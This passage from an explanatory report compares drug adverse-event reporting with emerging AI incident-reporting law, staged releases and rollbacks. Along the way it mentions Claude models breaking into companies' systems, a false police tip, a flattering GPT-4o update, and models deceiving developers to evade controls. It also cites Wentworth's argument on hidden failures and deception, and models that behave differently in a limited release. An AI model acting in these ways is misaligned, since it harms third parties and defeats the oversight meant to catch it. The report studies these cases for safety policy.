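Even a complete log may not show how much people use a system. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 image-analysis programs at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Some of them process scans automatically even if no doctor looks at the results, so the number of runs overstates their use. The counts still help staff find breakdowns. When one program's weekly count fell to zero, staff discovered that scans were no longer reaching it because technicians had started labelling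 them differently.

A larger problem is that the harm often happens outside the conversation. Sentinel can link a prescription to a later hospital stay because the same insurer usually pays for both. If a chatbot advises someone to stop taking their medicine and they end up in hospital, the AI company has a record of the advice and the insurer has a record of the stay, so neither can link the two. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, would like monitoring eventually to include users' health outcomes (*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, 2026). They expect this to be difficult because different organisations hold the data. A network like Sentinel could in principle query both AI companies and insurers, but it would need a way to match their records without exposing people's private chats.

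The FDA could also study dabigatran without relying on Boehringer Ingelheim, because insurers held the records. AI developers hold their own products' logs, so outsiders usually have to rely on the developer's counts. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models are becoming harder to oversee, so developers may learn less from their own logs in future.

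Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, may have no central log of their use. Hosting companies can count what happens on their own servers, but people can also run these models privately. Someone estimating how often such a model causes harm would know neither how many people had used it nor how many conversations had led to harm.

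## Who must report, who can act, and when it is too late

Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) points out that private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems perform after release. Outsiders may therefore not learn about a harm until a company tells them. Drug companies have a similar advantage, but since 1962 American law has reduced it by requiring them to report adverse reactions to the FDA.

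### What drug companies must report

An American drug company has 15 days to tell the FDA about an adverse event that is serious and unexpected. Serious events include those that kill a patient, put their life at risk, send them to hospital, or cause lasting disability or a birth defect. An event is unexpected if the drug's label does not mention it.

If a doctor or patient reports such an event, the company must pass it on whether or not it believes the drug caused it. The company must pass on events from its own studies after approval only if it sees a reasonable possibility that the drug caused them. This gives the company more discretion, which it could misuse. Merck's staff, for example, disagreed over how to classify a death in a rofecoxib trial.

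Companies also report less urgent events to the FDA, every three months for the first three years after approval and then once a year. European regulators require companies to write a broader review of the evidence on a drug's benefits and risks. It is normally due every six months for the first two years on sale, every year for the next two, and every three years after that. These reviews make companies look for patterns that can't be seen in any single report.

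### Why a drug's maker is responsible for its warnings

A company can submit every report on time and still fail to act on them. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court considered who is responsible when that happens. Diana Levine, a musician, went to a clinic with a migraine in 2000, and staff injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan, using a quick method called IV push. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and surgeons amputated her forearm. A Vermont jury found that Wyeth had not warned adequately of this danger. Wyeth argued that it could not be liable because the FDA had approved the label.

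The Court ruled 6–3 against Wyeth. FDA rules let a company strengthen a warning without waiting for approval. Wyeth said that the rules allowed this only in response to new information, but the Court replied that a new analysis of old data counts. Levine had presented evidence of at least 20 earlier cases in which a Phenergan injection led to gangrene and an amputation. When Wyeth first learned of such a case, in 1967, it told the FDA and worked with the agency to change the label. The Court said that as amputations continued, Wyeth could have analysed the growing number of cases and added a stronger warning.

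The justices also had a practical reason for holding the company responsible. The FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, while "manufacturers have superior access to information about their drugs", especially once the drugs are on sale. The Court added that lawsuits help uncover unknown dangers and give companies a reason to disclose risks promptly.

Under this reasoning, Wyeth was responsible because it sold Phenergan and was in the best position to learn about the drug's harms. Whether Wyeth had designed the drug did not matter. Chemists at the French company Rhône-Poulenc first made the active ingredient in the 1940s.

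In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito argued that juries are poorly placed to second-guess the FDA, because they see the patient a drug injured but not the patients it helped. Levine's 20 cases have this weakness. They show that the danger was real, but nobody could calculate how common such injuries were without knowing the number of injections. Still, a company does not need a precise rate to warn doctors about a risk of amputation.

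In 2011 the Court ruled in *PLIVA v. Mensing* that patients could not bring such claims against makers of generic drugs, who have to copy the brand-name label. A business that builds a product on another company's AI model is in a somewhat similar position, because it may receive the complaints but usually can't change the model.

### From a new warning to withdrawal

Before 2007, the FDA could not order a company to change a drug's label. It spent more than a year negotiating with Merck before VIGOR's heart results appeared on rofecoxib's label in April 2002. Congress has since given it that power, and it can now respond to a harm in several ways:

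1. Warn doctors and the public.
2. Tell the company to change the label. The company has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why it disagrees, and the FDA can then order the change.
3. Require new studies, or restrict who can supply and receive the drug, as it did with natalizumab.
4. Ask the company to stop selling the drug.
5. Withdraw its approval, after offering the company a hearing.

Companies usually stop selling a drug before the FDA formally withdraws its approval. If a company refuses, withdrawal can be slow. In October 2020 the FDA proposed withdrawing its approval of Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, after a large trial found no benefit. The maker contested this, and the approval did not end until April 2023. The government can suspend an approval immediately if a drug poses an imminent hazard, but it has hardly ever done so.

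### High-risk AI systems in Europe

The European Union's AI Act applies many of its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 72, a system's provider, meaning the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities in the country where they happened. An incident is serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

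artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* gives the deadlines. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or that there is a reasonable likelihood it did. It has at most 15 days from when it learns of the incident, 10 days if somebody died, and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of the law. The first report can be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, but it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause until it has told the authorities. They have seven days to take appropriate measures.

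Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since 2 August 2026, but a law passed that July has left them with little practical effect for now. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts. It did not postpone the two articles by name, but it did postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk, and without these the articles have almost nothing to cover. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, listed incident reporting among the rules that lawmakers planned to delay.

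Even after those dates, a high-risk system already on the market will generally be exempt unless its design changes significantly or public authorities use it. The European Commission also missed its August 2025 deadline for issuing guidance on Article 73, publishing only a draft that September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). It now has until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

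### The models behind chatbots

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and these already apply. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the Commission. The AI Office has had full powers to investigate and enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*. The Commission can demand information, access to a model, or its recall, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

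Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, led the drafting of a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists its deadlines:

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters | 5 days |
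| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report must describe the harm, the events that led to it, the model involved and the company's response. The company then sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must analyse the cause and include any related near misses. Companies must keep their records for at least five years.

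The code also requires companies to look for incidents beyond their own logs. According to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), they must monitor news stories, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report problems. Companies that don't sign the code must still obey the Act, but they can comply in another way. Meta declined to sign in July 2025.

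### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

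The law defines an incident narrowly. The definition covers deaths or injuries that result from theft of a model's parameters or loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

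Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These are due every three months by default, so they resemble the periodic reports on drugs. Members of the public can also report incidents, and the law protects certain employees who disclose dangers. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but SB 53 does not let it order a model off the market.

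New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers and publish annual reports. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

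| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law | Drug companies | FDA | 15 days | Coded data from each report, but not the narrative |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | 2 to 15 days | No general right to see reports |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most powerful general-purpose models | AI Office | 2 to 15 days | No general right to see reports |
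| SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Anonymised annual summaries, from 2027 |
| RAISE Act | Large developers | New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Annual reports |

The AI deadlines are at least as strict as the FDA's, but outsiders will learn much less from the reports. An academic can download the FDA's data and look for patterns the agency has missed. Under the AI laws, only officials can examine the individual reports, and an annual summary with no company names would not show whether one model causes more trouble than another.

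### Which past incidents these rules would cover

The flattering GPT-4o update would probably not have been a critical safety incident under SB 53. Under the EU code, OpenAI would have had to report it only if it had led to something like serious harm to a user's health. The break-ins by Claude models are more likely to be reportable under the code, because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches and applies both before and after a model's release. The false tip to the Philadelphia police was too minor to fall under any of these rules.

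If a 15-day rule had covered the false tip, Anthropic would have met the deadline, because the 15 days begin when the company learns of an incident, and it told the police nine days after discovering the tip. A short deadline does little good if a company takes months to notice a problem, so the duty to look for incidents matters more than the length of the deadline.

### Mandatory reports for severe harms, voluntary reports for the rest

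In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) propose a national reporting system for the United States. They reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems and compared the designs of 11 systems, which cover drugs, vaccines, aircraft, self-driving cars, cyberattacks and AI.

They recommend requiring the main AI developers to report a short list of severe events, such as safety-critical failures, security breaches and malicious behaviour by a model. Users and businesses could report these and less serious problems voluntarily. The government would start with narrow definitions and revise them as it learned more, much as California has repeatedly amended its data-breach law to cover new kinds of information, including biometric data. Existing systems would take the reports where possible, so a fault in an AI medical device would be reported to the FDA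 and one in an aircraft to the aviation authorities.

One objection is cost. America's AI Safety Institute had a budget of only $10 million in 2024, while Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in Anthropic. Gailmard and colleagues reply that a government can start small, use existing agencies and expand later. They cite the federal cybersecurity agency, which spends almost $3 billion a year, as an example of success on a modest budget. That budget is too large to be very reassuring, though the agency does far more than collect reports.

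The cost depends mainly on how many reports arrive. Suppose that AI has a billion users and 1 in 10,000 of them sends a report each year. At 15 minutes per report, reading them would take about 15 full-time staff:

1,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000 × 0.25 hours = 25,000 hours

If 1 in 100 users sent a report, the same work would take about 1,500 people. Software could sort most of the reports first, so this is probably affordable for a national government, but not for an office with a dozen staff.

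Trivial reports could also bury the important ones, so Gailmard and colleagues want the mandatory list to be short. But a short list leaves out early signs of trouble. Before Claude models broke into real companies' systems, Anthropic had seen milder versions of the same behaviour, which would not have been on any list of severe events. Voluntary reports could fill this gap, but Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that under-reporting is common in voluntary systems. Doctors, for example, fail to report the large majority of drug reactions.

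Companies also have reasons to stay silent, such as the fear of lawsuits. Several of the 11 systems encourage reporting by protecting those who do it. The best example is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA runs the system because pilots are more willing to confide in an agency that cannot punish them.

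Protecting AI developers too generously would weaken the pressure that the Supreme Court valued in *Wyeth v. Levine*. If Wyeth could have escaped liability by reporting each amputation, it would have had less reason to warn doctors. A sensible compromise is to protect the act of reporting but not the conduct that caused the harm. The European Commission has taken a step towards this by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice, and a company's own lawyers may too.

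### When trial and correction fails

All these systems rely on people noticing a harm and then fixing it. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that this is exactly what may fail in the most dangerous cases. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. In most fields, engineers try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it.
2. If this also works for advanced AI, people will probably find and fix its problems before they become catastrophic.
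3. A catastrophe is therefore most likely if the process fails for some reason.
4. Researchers who want to prevent one should concentrate on the ways it could fail.

It could fail because AI improves so suddenly that developers have to get a dangerous system right the first time, or because a system behaves well in order to deceive them. Wentworth concentrates on simpler possibilities, such as hidden problems. He imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages. The programmers stop their software from displaying the messages, so customers have the same problems but the executive no longer sees them. Wentworth thinks that training a model on people's approval fixes some problems but also hides others, because it rewards the model for making mistakes that people overlook.

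The flattering GPT-4o update partly supports this argument, since it did well in the A/B test, but other users soon noticed the problem. Training on people's approval can hide a problem from them without hiding it from everyone, so developers have good reason to check models with methods that played no part in training.

People may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for the home. The generator works, and the person publishes the plans. Nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb, and testing the generator would not have prompted them to ask. By the time people discover the danger, anyone can build such a bomb.

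Asking the AI what to worry about might not help either. Wentworth compares the user to a medieval lord watching a stranger make gunpowder. If one adviser says the powder will explode and another says it grants visions, the lord doesn't know enough to tell who is right. He could test the powder, but that would mean mixing explosives on the instructions of someone he may not be able to trust.

Finally, some harms take too long to appear. Wentworth's example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but slowly poisoned people. He says that only a large test lasting decades could have revealed the problem, but there were warning signs much earlier. In 1924, workers died of lead poisoning while making the additive, and the next year public health experts warned about exhaust fumes. The harm continued at least partly because people discounted these warnings, so listening to outsiders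 would have helped here too.

One objection is that organisations hide problems all the time and humanity has survived. Wentworth replies that people could hardly have wiped out humanity with twentieth-century technology, but may be able to with advanced AI. That answers the objection if AI does become so powerful. The argument shows where a catastrophe would probably come from if one happened, but not how likely trial and correction is to fail.

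### Exposing a few people first

Drug researchers partly address failures that can't be undone by keeping the first failure small. Since the TGN1412 trial, regulators have expected them to leave a delay between the first volunteers' doses for this reason.

AI developers can do something similar by giving a new model to a small group before everyone else. The EU code lists staged access among measures that may be suitable for reducing risk, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Suppose a company with 800 million users gives an update to 1% of them, and the update seriously harms 1 in 100,000 people who receive it. It would seriously harm about 80 people in the first group, compared with about 8,000 if everyone had received it. But the company can prevent the other cases only if it notices the 80 among 8 million users and connects them with the update.

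Staged exposure works best for harms that are common, quick and easy to recognise. If a drug harms 1 in 1,000 people, the first volunteer has only a 0.1% chance of revealing the harm. Waiting a week between stages will not reveal a harm that takes 18 months to appear, as the difference in heart attacks and strokes did in the APPROVe trial of rofecoxib.

A small release can also miss harms that appear only when many people use a model. A few thousand people using it to write fake product reviews may do little damage, but a hundred million could make all reviews worthless. A model that can detect that it is in a limited release may also behave differently in a wider one.

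The most serious gap is in handling harms that spread beyond the first group. Unlike most drugs, an AI agent with internet access can affect people who have never used it, even if it has only one user. If someone in a small trial used a model to create a contagious disease, the trial's size would not limit the harm. For harms like these, developers need to find the danger before giving anyone access, or limit what the model can do.

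### What a company can take back

A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it faster than a drug company can recall a pill. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o. Users don't have to return anything or even hear about the change. But a rollback cannot undo harm already done, and it brings back any faults of the earlier version. Users may also object. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many complained that it soon restored the model for paying customers.

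After a company publishes a model's parameters, it can warn users, release a corrected version and ask websites to take down the old one, but it can't delete private copies. A regulator that ordered a recall would have the same problem. Tablets missed by a recall eventually get used up or expire, but a copied file can last indefinitely, and its owner can remove the model's safeguards with further training.

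Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned certain AI systems that produce sexual images of children or realistic intimate images of people without their consent (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). If users get round a system's safeguards, its provider must take corrective measures, but only those that are reasonable given how it released the system, and the amending law gives open-source release as an example. This is fair to providers, who can't do the impossible, but it leaves the public less protected after an open-source release, so developers should test a model more thoroughly before releasing it this way.

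Frequent updates also make it hard to trace a harm to a particular AI model. A drug's molecule normally stays the same while it is on sale, so evidence can accumulate for decades. Phenergan had been on the market for over 50 years when the Supreme Court considered its label. OpenAI introduced GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 within about seven months. At that pace, a harm that took 18 months to develop would span around eight versions, and researchers could hardly tell which was responsible. By the time they published a study of one version, most people would be using another.

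Evidence about an old version is still useful if later versions share its fault, as they often do. But someone has to test whether the new version has the fault, and the developer's own staff are best able to do this. The FDA has a partial solution for AI medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future changes and how it will test them, and once the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This works for changes that the manufacturer can specify in advance, but specifying them is much harder for a general-purpose model whose abilities may change in unexpected ways.

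A rollback can also destroy evidence if the company deletes the faulty version. The EU code makes companies keep their documents for five years, but investigators need the model itself to test whether it gives the same harmful answer. A developer can prevent this by saving a complete copy of the model and its surrounding software before replacing them. The copy takes some storage space, but it lets the company protect users immediately and lets investigators test the faulty version later.
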